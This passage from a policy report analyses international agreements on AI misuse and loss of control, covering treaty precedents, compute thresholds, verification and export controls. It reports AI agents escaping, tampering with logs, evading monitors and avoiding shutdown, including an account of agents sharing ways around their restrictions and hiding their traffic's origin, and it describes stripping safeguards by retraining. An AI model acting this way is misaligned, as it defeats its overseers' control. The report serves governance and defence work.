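| Everyone else | Could shelter attackers and careless hosting companies | Could shelter a relocated laboratory or an escaped agent |

The first row is the same for both risks, and neither kind of agreement would last long without the states in it. The states in the second row become more important as training gets cheaper. Chip suppliers matter much more for loss of control than for misuse. The remaining states matter somewhat more for misuse, though their absence would weaken an agreement gradually rather than end it.

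### Precedents

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is the natural model for broad rules against misuse. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds even states that disliked it. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to make hosting companies check their customers.

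The analogy fails mainly because weights are easy to copy. A government can count and guard its enriched uranium, but it cannot secure a file that thousands of people already have. Resolution 1540 also does not restrict the great powers' own arsenals, whereas rules on AI would have to restrict companies those powers regard as national assets. Many governments have been slow to pass and enforce the laws the resolution requires, often because they lack money and staff. Since the United States and China can both veto a resolution, this route cannot get around a disagreement between them.

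Arms treaties between a few powers are a closer match for rules on frontier training. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five countries, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The negotiators could ignore everyone else because no other country could build a comparable force quickly. In AI, outsiders could catch up much sooner if the next developer is only a couple of years behind. An AI agreement would also have to cover private companies and activity inside data centres, which satellites cannot observe as they did missile silos.

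States outside the treaties eventually strained even the slower-moving ones. The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw by citing extraordinary events, and when the United States withdrew in 2002, it cited the danger of missiles from states outside the treaty. In 2019 it left another treaty with Russia, on intermediate-range missiles. The formal reason was Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China had never joined and was free to build such missiles.

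The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines wide membership with unequal duties. Five parties may keep nuclear weapons, while the others renounce them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. MIRI wants at least as many states to join its proposed AI agreement. An AI treaty could copy the bargain by letting a few states host frontier laboratories under inspection and guaranteeing the rest access to useful models. But while inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, the same AI model may help a company find its own vulnerabilities and help a criminal exploit them. The parties would have to agree on which models the states without frontier laboratories could safely have.

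### Why states without frontier laboratories might refuse

If a country with no frontier laboratory accepted limits on release, it would lose a cheap supply of models but no exports. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that developing countries choose Chinese open-weight models for their low cost and the control they offer. A ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep it even if relations with the supplier break down.

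Fear of being cut off is reasonable. Sharma points out that the United States capped developing countries' access to computing power in January 2025 and dropped the rule by May. While the rule was in force, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that restricted countries might turn to open models as an "escape hatch", since American controls applied to model weights only if they were unpublished. The controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 renewed the fear of being cut off. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) says erratic decisions about access to advanced models hinder America's effort to export AI.

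Relying on Chinese models also has drawbacks. Sharma compares the models to the telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold on generous credit. In 2006 ZTE lent Ethiopia $1.5 billion for a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia then had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. With AI, Sharma expects countries to become dependent on the cloud services, chips and training programmes that come with a model, and above all on the next release. For now, governments can switch suppliers fairly easily, and some South-East Asian developers have deliberately mixed American and Chinese models.

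That strategy works only while the suppliers compete. If the United States and China jointly restricted the best models, other countries could easily see the agreement as a cartel. They would give up the means to build their own systems while two rich countries kept theirs. They also couldn't be sure that the restrictions were about safety, particularly if the two governments alone set the danger threshold.

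But the supply of open models may shrink anyway. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. CNAS's summary of an October article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes China's draft export controls as a sign that the country may be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing is converging on a system in which developers would release basic abilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

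This changes what the other states would give up by joining a treaty. If Beijing may close off its best models without consulting anyone, a treaty that guarantees access to some of them could leave these states better off than no treaty. The guarantee would have to be hard to revoke, since they have already seen how quickly the great powers can change their minds.

The smallest concession is to leave less capable open models unrestricted. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and approves of industry proposals to exempt less capable models from mandatory testing. A school or tax office rarely needs a model that can hack a browser. This concession would become less attractive if the permitted models fell years behind the closed ones, so the parties might also have to offer stronger models through hosted services. Some governments would still refuse to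 send sensitive data to those services.

MIRI would add access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, technical help for poorer members and a smaller share of the costs. Sharma recommends that the United States offer open models worth adopting, affordable computing power and finance. Her aim is to compete with China, so an agreement could use only the part of her offer that stays below the danger threshold. MIRI's penalties for staying out include bans on importing AI services from non-parties and restrictions on chipmaking materials. Small countries would find it hard to hold out if both powers applied these penalties, but governments that join under pressure are less likely to spend money on enforcement.

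Several of these states already have some rules to build on. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, the United Arab Emirates has published a framework for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and India has issued guidance. The article also says that India and many poorer countries judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models, and on what conditions. An offer about access would therefore address their main concern more directly than another warning about catastrophe.

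### The talks so far

The United States and China, the two countries in the first row of the table, agreed to hold further talks on AI governance after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the agenda had included unexpected behaviour by AI systems and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, so both risks were already under discussion. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

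The September summit in Washington created a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' statements. The two match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may train or publish.

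Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both his speech and Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

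Bessent later named another result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not restrict a company's internal agents or the publication of model weights. AsiaOne reports that the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United Nations has a much broader forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with the scientific panel that published the preliminary report on AI. The assembly scheduled the dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, which gives countries without AI laboratories a place to set out their terms. But the dialogue covers only non-military AI, and it cannot bind governments because its mandate provides only for discussion and a summary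 by the chairs. A binding resolution would have to come from the Security Council, where Trump's opposition to global rules makes an American veto likely.

For now, the incident channel is the most practical result. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also connects only two governments. If an American or Chinese AI agent escaped to rented servers in a third country, someone would still have to warn that country and persuade it to act.

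## Deciding what the parties must promise and how it is checked

An incident channel lets governments warn each other, but it doesn't oblige them to prevent anything. Prevention requires promises about particular activities, and a promise helps only if it blocks a step necessary for the harm.

| Step | Promise that would block it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a dangerous model | Test before release, and withhold the weights if the model fails | Abilities that users add later |
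| Thieves copy a closed model | Guard the weights to an agreed standard | The best-resourced spies |
| An attacker rents servers or orders materials | Hosting companies check customers, and DNA suppliers screen orders | Attackers with their own hardware and samples |
| A developer trains an agent it may be unable to control | Limit the size of training runs | Better algorithms and secret runs |
| Staff put the agent to work | Test before internal use, restrict its access and report incidents | Behaviour that the tests miss |
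| Agents run in large numbers | Register and monitor large-scale serving | Small groups on unmonitored chips |

### Promises against misuse

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any other model. A treaty would have to specify what the testers do and what happens if a model fails. Testers should first retrain an open-weight model as a malicious user would, because its safeguards are easy to remove. They should also set the pass mark well below the danger level, because people will keep improving the model after release. If developers could still release a model that failed, governments would learn of the risk from the test, but the test would not reduce it.

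An article in Just Security recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks, which gives the parties options between free publication and a permanent ban. A model that is good at finding software flaws could go first to trusted defenders, then to customers of a hosted service, and be released for download after software makers have had about six months to fix the flaws it finds. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen should stay closed, because waiting six months would not make it safer.

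Promises that cover later steps toward an attack matter when the earlier ones fail. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. A treaty could make it compulsory and also cover the makers of benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Screening works equally well whether the attacker used a published model, a stolen one or no AI at all. But it doesn't stop an attacker who already has a sample of the pathogen, and an attacker may be able to get around it by finding one careless supplier abroad.

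### Promises against loss of control

A rule on internal deployment has to take effect before staff start relying on the model. It could require the developer to test the model first, limit which systems its agents can change, and keep logs where the agents cannot reach them. Inspectors could also hold a drill to time how long the developer takes to stop every copy of a model, including copies doing valuable work. A drill would cost little, and it would show whether managers are willing to order a shutdown and whether the shutdown works. It would not show how an agent behaves when it is trying to avoid being stopped.

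The threshold for reporting incidents should be low, because a report made only after a company has lost control in the strict sense would come too late to be useful. Companies should also have to report warning signs, such as agents that tamper with logs, evade their monitors or run without permission. They will worry about disclosing their methods to foreign rivals, but a first report could cover only what the agents did, whether they are still running and whose systems they reached. That would reveal little about how the company trained the agents.

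MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty suggests that the United States and China could start modestly, by telling each other about major training runs in advance and periodically disclosing the abilities and hardware of their most important systems. Oversight of companies that run many copies of a model could build on those disclosures. If a company had declared that it was running 20,000 copies in a data centre, inspectors could compare that figure with what they found there.

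### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further, and turns the promises on training into numbers.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
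| Owning chips worth up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed outside monitored facilities |
| Owning a larger cluster | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of total FLOP, and let officials review the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

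Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit computing power, and set the threshold for the ban slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The low threshold leaves room for error and for better algorithms.

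The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, if they used a fast number format and ran at half their rated speed. At the slower speed used earlier, 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the times are 18 days and about five years. Either way, somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitored band within weeks but would need years to reach the ban.

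Parties would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore relies heavily on sales records, informants and domestic police.

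The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine all of these numbers. If the computation needed to train a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them eight months after one year and under three months after two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate.

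The restrictions would cover methods that greatly increase general abilities or reduce the computing power needed, ways of spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so officials could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. This is still the hardest promise in the draft to check, because two researchers can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without the electricity use that draws attention to a data centre.

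Someone must also update the numbers when they become outdated. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave this power to a council of 15 states that would usually decide by majority. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. The head of the treaty's technical body can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Two governments can act faster than 15, but other countries would have little say over limits that bind their companies.

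### Models that already exist

All of this is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues admit that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control serving, and that this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. They also accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already published. The draft limits only how much further anyone may train them.

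Published models with 27 to 122 billion parameters show how large this gap is. At one byte per parameter, the smallest takes up 27 gigabytes and fits on one H100 chip. The largest takes up 122 gigabytes and needs two chips, or one if its owner compresses it to half a byte per parameter. Under the draft, anyone could own 16 such chips without telling an inspector. Those chips, in two servers of eight, could run about 120 agents based on the smallest model or about 100 based on the largest, allowing 10 gigabytes of working memory per agent as before.

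Much stronger models would also fit within the limit. GLM-5.3 needs only one server, so 16 chips could run 64 agents based on it, and 11 sites of that size could run a group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Kimi K3 could fit too, even though holding its weights takes 18 H100s, which is just over the limit, because the draft counts a chip's speed and ignores its memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 H200s could run Kimi K3 while counting as only 12 H100-equivalents.

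Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might later have to lower the limit to eight, but GLM-5.3 would still fit within it. A limit low enough to exclude the 27-billion-parameter model would require inspectors to track individual chips and, before long, powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable.

The cap on further training would not close the gap either. It would prevent large upgrades to old models, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the amount anyone would have to report.

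How much this matters depends on which models developers have published by the time a treaty takes effect. If the best downloadable models could do only limited damage, the parties could tolerate thousands of unmonitored copies. The draft is therefore much more useful before somebody publishes a very dangerous model than after. It would also need promises about closed models that companies had already trained above the new limit, because a single theft or release could put one of them on those unmonitored chips.

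### What other states can see

A foreign government learns of an open-weight model's release when everyone else does. It can download the files, test them and compare them with the version that inspectors approved. It usually knows who published them, unless a thief posted them anonymously. But by then it is too late to stop the model from spreading, so the evidence can only help the government punish the developer and prepare defences.

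A secret training run is much harder to see, but governments that discover it in time can still demand an inspection, cut off supplies or, under MIRI's draft, eventually attack the data centre. They might not have long, because at the chip speed used earlier, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The draft requires each party to update its list of clusters at least every 90 days, so a run could start and finish between two updates. Inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously or have the right to arrive at short notice.

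Internal use of a finished model can begin the day after training ends, and outsiders can't see it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing a company's public products would not reveal what it runs privately.

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They say inspectors would have to confirm four things: that a developer produced its models and their outputs as it claims, that the models and outputs pass the required tests, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever of these is checked least reliably. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating in known data centres but find only 40% of hidden ones, a cheat would build a hidden one and have a 60%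 chance of escaping detection.

Using several independent methods for the same part helps. If three such methods each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Baker and colleagues propose six such methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and the like. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

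### Checking training

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre could prove that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. The data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. It would pass if the record was accurate and left too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run.

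A high limit on training is easier to check than a low one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 2.9 million of them, nearly a third, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only about 29,000, or 0.3%, which inspectors could easily mistake for a measurement error. The low limit that makes MIRI's draft more protective would therefore require much more accurate records. A cheat could also split a run between several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even centres with about 5,000 chips.

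They consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data freely with one another but allow only a little data in and out of the group. That would be enough to serve customers text, but not enough for groups of chips to train a model together, which requires exchanging much more data. The limits would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the developer's code.

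Such limits would work less well against reinforcement learning, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, and on the chips this looks like ordinary running of a model for users. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first, general stage of training and say that agreements may later have to cover the rest of it.

### Checking serving

Inspectors could monitor every use of a model only if they knew where every copy was. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-guarded data centre and watching it closely. This is possible only for a closed model, because once a developer has published the weights, inspectors can never be sure they have found every copy.

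Some methods for checking training would also work for large-scale serving. An inspector could take a sample of a model's recorded answers, run the same questions through the declared model and see whether the answers match. They may not match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic can make the same model give slightly different answers. The records would also contain customers' private questions, so the data centre would have to store them securely.

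These methods mostly do not work for small-scale serving. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would help much, since so few people need to be involved, or that power sensors would detect so little activity. They think security features in the chips might one day work, for example by keeping a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips could decrypt them. That could protect a closed frontier model, but not one whose unencrypted weights anyone can download.

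Many of the methods still need years of work.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large clusters are | Visits, sales records and intelligence | Available now, but weak for small sites |
| Whether staff are hiding something | Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Whether chips are training together | Limits on connections between groups | Minor changes to existing technology |
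| What each chip is doing | Secure devices attached to the chips | Up to two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Secure computing areas inside the chips | Simple versions exist, but a capable state might defeat them |
| Where every copy of a closed model is | Guarding the weights in one place | Depends on much better security |

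Scher and colleagues reported in November 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on mechanisms for monitoring chips remotely, and expected good versions to take another two to five years. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies. Frequent inspections can make up for some missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart stress, but governments would have to let foreign officials into buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets.

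Testing a model before publication avoids part of this difficulty, because anyone can compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that the published model is the one the testers examined. The developer of a closed model could show inspectors one version and use another, and only secure hardware or constant supervision would rule that out.

### How current rules treat published weights

American export law has traditionally not restricted published information. According to an article in Lawfare, the main export regulations exclude such information if it meets certain criteria, such as being generally available to the public. The short-lived rule of January 2025 made a similar exception for open models because, according to Caixin Global (2025), their economic and social benefits appeared to outweigh the potential threats.

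Closed models have since faced much stricter treatment. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes a June order to Anthropic that required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The order restricted a service that the company could monitor and withdraw, but the usual exception for published information covers open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models only if governments apply them at the right points.

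American courts could also limit what the United States can promise. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. Negotiators would be wise to do the same, because a treaty does not override the American constitution. Narrow criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would make a rule on publishing weights more likely to survive a lawsuit than a general power to forbid publication.

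China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 nearly reverse the American approach. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of those models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

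The exemption would therefore cover only existing open models, and Beijing could still examine new ones before release. Exporters must already register certain transfers under the system while the government considers comments on the draft. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

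China's commerce ministry says one purpose of the export controls is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software autonomously. But some of the categories protect state secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the proposed bans core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. A model trained on public data could be just as useful to a hacker and fall outside those bans. China would still have a licensing office that could enforce a promise about dangerous releases if it added a test of what each model can do.

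The European Union's AI Act regulates developers that offer general-purpose models on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Publishing the weights does not remove a developer's main duties, and in this respect the Act is closer to what an agreement would need than the American or Chinese rules are. The Act is less useful for internal deployment, since its duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market.

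Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that small models can fall below the European threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so training a model with 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the European threshold but nearly five times MIRI's limit. Gomes adds that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing the safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

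### The objection that restrictions backfire

Gomes also makes a broader case against restricting open weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For many of the others, downloading a model is one of the few ways to build their own AI system. If rich countries restrict these models without providing an alternative, he argues, people will turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and foreign services with little oversight. Governments would then know less about how people use AI, and the risk might not fall.

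As evidence, he notes that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations prohibited. He also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own interface. He concludes that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place.

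This evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The smuggling shows that people evade controls on chips, which is at least as big a problem for Gomes's own proposal to put safeguards in the chips. The survey concerns office workers who use public chatbots without permission. The retraining experiment used OpenAI's service, where OpenAI can inspect what customers submit, change the service or close accounts, which nobody can do for a model on someone else's server. An attacker who runs a downloaded model privately is already invisible, so withholding the next model would not make that attacker harder to see.

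Gomes makes a stronger case about ordinary users. According to another article in Just Security, if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, this would probably not slow China down, and the world would build on Chinese models instead. That is a good argument against acting alone, but it would be weaker if both countries withheld the same kinds of model.

Gomes's alternative begins with three rules for new chips. The chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying, and report regularly to an oversight body. He accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years. The second rule has a further problem, because once a developer publishes usable weights, people can copy them to hardware that ignores the rule. It would work only if the developer released the model in a locked form, which is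 itself a restriction on open weights.

The two sides are closer than the title of Gomes's paper suggests. He mainly objects to restriction without an alternative, and he thinks monitored clouds and subsidised access would keep more users where governments can see them. An agreement could withhold only the models that fail a test for serious danger, leave the rest unrestricted and offer supervised access to the strongest. His objection would still apply to countries that do not trust the supervisors, so those countries would need some say in choosing them.

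### Promises that serve both risks

A single test at the end of training, before anyone uses the model, could check for both help with weapons and signs that the model evades control. Waiting until release to test would be too late for an agent that staff have been using for months. The developer would need a second test before publishing the weights, because a model that is safe behind a company's monitoring may not be safe without it.

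Better protection of model weights would obstruct both a thief and an AI agent trying to copy itself. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a model to ten megabits per second, copying Kimi K3's compressed weights would take 13 days instead of three hours, giving security staff much longer to notice. The servers could still send out roughly 300,000 tokens of text every second. The limit would not stop a thief with access to the building from carrying the weights out on a disk.

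Limits on chip supply would slow a state outside the agreement but hardly affect a criminal who needs one rented server. These limits can also support other promises. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers use its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. A government that wanted the chips would then have a reason to accept inspections.

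The same inspectors could check much of this. Baker and colleagues note that rules on testing, training limits and even sharing access to models look quite different but raise largely the same problem of finding out what models, data and code a developer actually used. An inspector trained to check one of these rules would therefore have much of the training needed to check the others. Screening DNA orders is different work and would probably fall to the health and customs officials who already deal with dangerous pathogens.

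## Testing four possible agreements against both risks

An agreement with good promises can still fail if the wrong states join it, so negotiators have to test promises and membership together. The four agreements below illustrate such a test and are simpler than anything governments would sign.

| Agreement | Parties | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| A. Training limit | The United States and China | No training run larger than the largest so far |
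| B. Release test | Nearly every state | Test capable models before release, and withhold any that fail |
| C. Paired agreements | The United States, China and the chip suppliers for training; nearly every state for release | The limit from A and the test from B, plus checks on people who rent computing power |
| D. Global halt | Nearly every state | No training anywhere near today's frontier, and large clusters only in monitored buildings |

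We assume that the parties keep their promises and that the chip suppliers in C and D refuse to sell to states that stay out. We have given none of the four agreements a rule on internal deployment, because negotiators could easily leave one out.

Each agreement faces the same four cases. The entries come from reasoning about what each promise would block, and nobody has measured them.

| Case | A. Training limit | B. Release test | C. Paired agreements | D. Global halt |
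|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's laboratory publishes a dangerously capable model | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented for new models, missed for existing ones |
| A non-party publishes a model six months behind the frontier | Missed | Missed, with some warning | Delayed | Delayed |
| An agent escapes during internal deployment in a party | Delayed | Missed | Delayed | Delayed for longer |
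| A non-party trains at the frontier on rented or hidden chips | Missed, unless it rents them in a party | Missed | Delayed | Delayed |

### The less obvious entries

A global halt on training would not stop a company from publishing a model it had already trained, so the halt would also need a rule on releasing models.

Only China is about six months behind the United States, so for now a non-party could publish such a model only if China stayed out. If China refused to join the release test, having 190 other states sign would make little difference to what people could download. The test would still give some warning, because people who had examined the parties' models would know roughly what to expect from a non-party half a year later. If China joined, a non-party could publish such a model only after catching up or stealing a strong model's weights. Refusing to sell chips would slow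 a country that was trying to catch up but would do little to prevent theft.

How long a training limit delays an escape depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous agent. Suppose it takes ten times the permitted amount today. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, a developer could train the agent legally in about two years, and if it fell tenfold, in one. A halt with a limit a hundred times lower would extend these times to about six years and three years. Restrictions on algorithm research, like those in the MIRI draft, could lengthen the delay further. But neither a limit nor a halt would help if a finished model were already capable of escaping, because companies could still give their existing models the kind of hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

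Rented chips are easier to control than hidden ones if somebody adds up the hosting companies' records. Suppose a non-party splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among 20 hosting companies in different countries, so that each company sees a job of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If companies have to report only customers who use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, none of them reports anything. Even with a lower threshold, 20 national authorities that never compared their files would each see only a moderately large customer. Splitting the run would make training slower and more difficult, but a government that wanted a frontier model badly enough might accept that.

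### How failure would first show

Under the training limit, the first sign of failure would probably be a rise in attacks using downloaded models, which could happen even if both governments kept their promises. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing held its first AI dialogue with Washington while courting other countries with open-source AI. China could sign a training limit and continue courting them this way. The two governments could add a rule on release quite quickly, since they would need nobody else's consent, but they could not retrieve models already published.

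The release test would fail less visibly. A company might submit fewer models for testing while its staff used much better ones, and outsiders would see only that it released products less often. If the company lost control of its agents, someone outside it might notice first. In the spring of 2026, according to Khalid, OpenAI's agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions and notes on hiding the origin of their traffic. None of that involved releasing a model. Governments could also require companies to test models before using them internally. Amending a treaty with nearly every state would take years, but the few states with frontier laboratories could change their own laws in the meantime.

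The paired agreements are weakest where their memberships differ. A state that had promised only to test models before release might start building a frontier data centre, perhaps with chips bought through intermediaries. The fastest one so far took about four months to build, but Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site. If the parties to the training agreement noticed when construction began, they would have about four months to a year to bring that state into the agreement or cut off its supplies.

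A single reckless developer could cause a global halt to fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects will never have enough computing power to matter, but a halt meant to last for decades would have to stop any that eventually did. Early signs of failure would include missing chips and researchers who suddenly stopped publishing.

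The end date of a halt could also cause trouble. Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit AI, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The parties could extend the agreement by two years. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing for a burst of training. Inspectors might see companies reserving electricity and chips well before any broke a rule.

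Finke thinks a year without incidents would be only weak evidence that the limits could safely be relaxed, and points out that somebody who wanted to keep them could cause incidents on purpose. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Better policing of criminals could therefore halve the total without making anyone's agents easier to control, so the parties would have to count misuse and loss of control separately.

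If a great power abandoned a halt, the others would probably follow, and the protection against both risks would end at the same time. Before following, they could threaten sanctions or sabotage. The powers could also agree beforehand to keep the release rules even if the training limits ended, which would leave them with something like the release test.

### Proposals that combine layers

Several published proposals already combine rules on training with rules on release. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (posted in July 2025) describes four institutions. Each state would regulate its own developers in stages, from risk assessments before large training runs to official approval before release. An international agency would set common standards, check that states enforced them and share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would bar states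 without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a single secure project.

Under the plan, only developers of the largest models would need to notify the government before training, but smaller models would also be tested before release, so a developer could not avoid the release test by training just below the threshold. Regulators could also test large models during training and might spot a dangerous agent before the company's staff relied on it.

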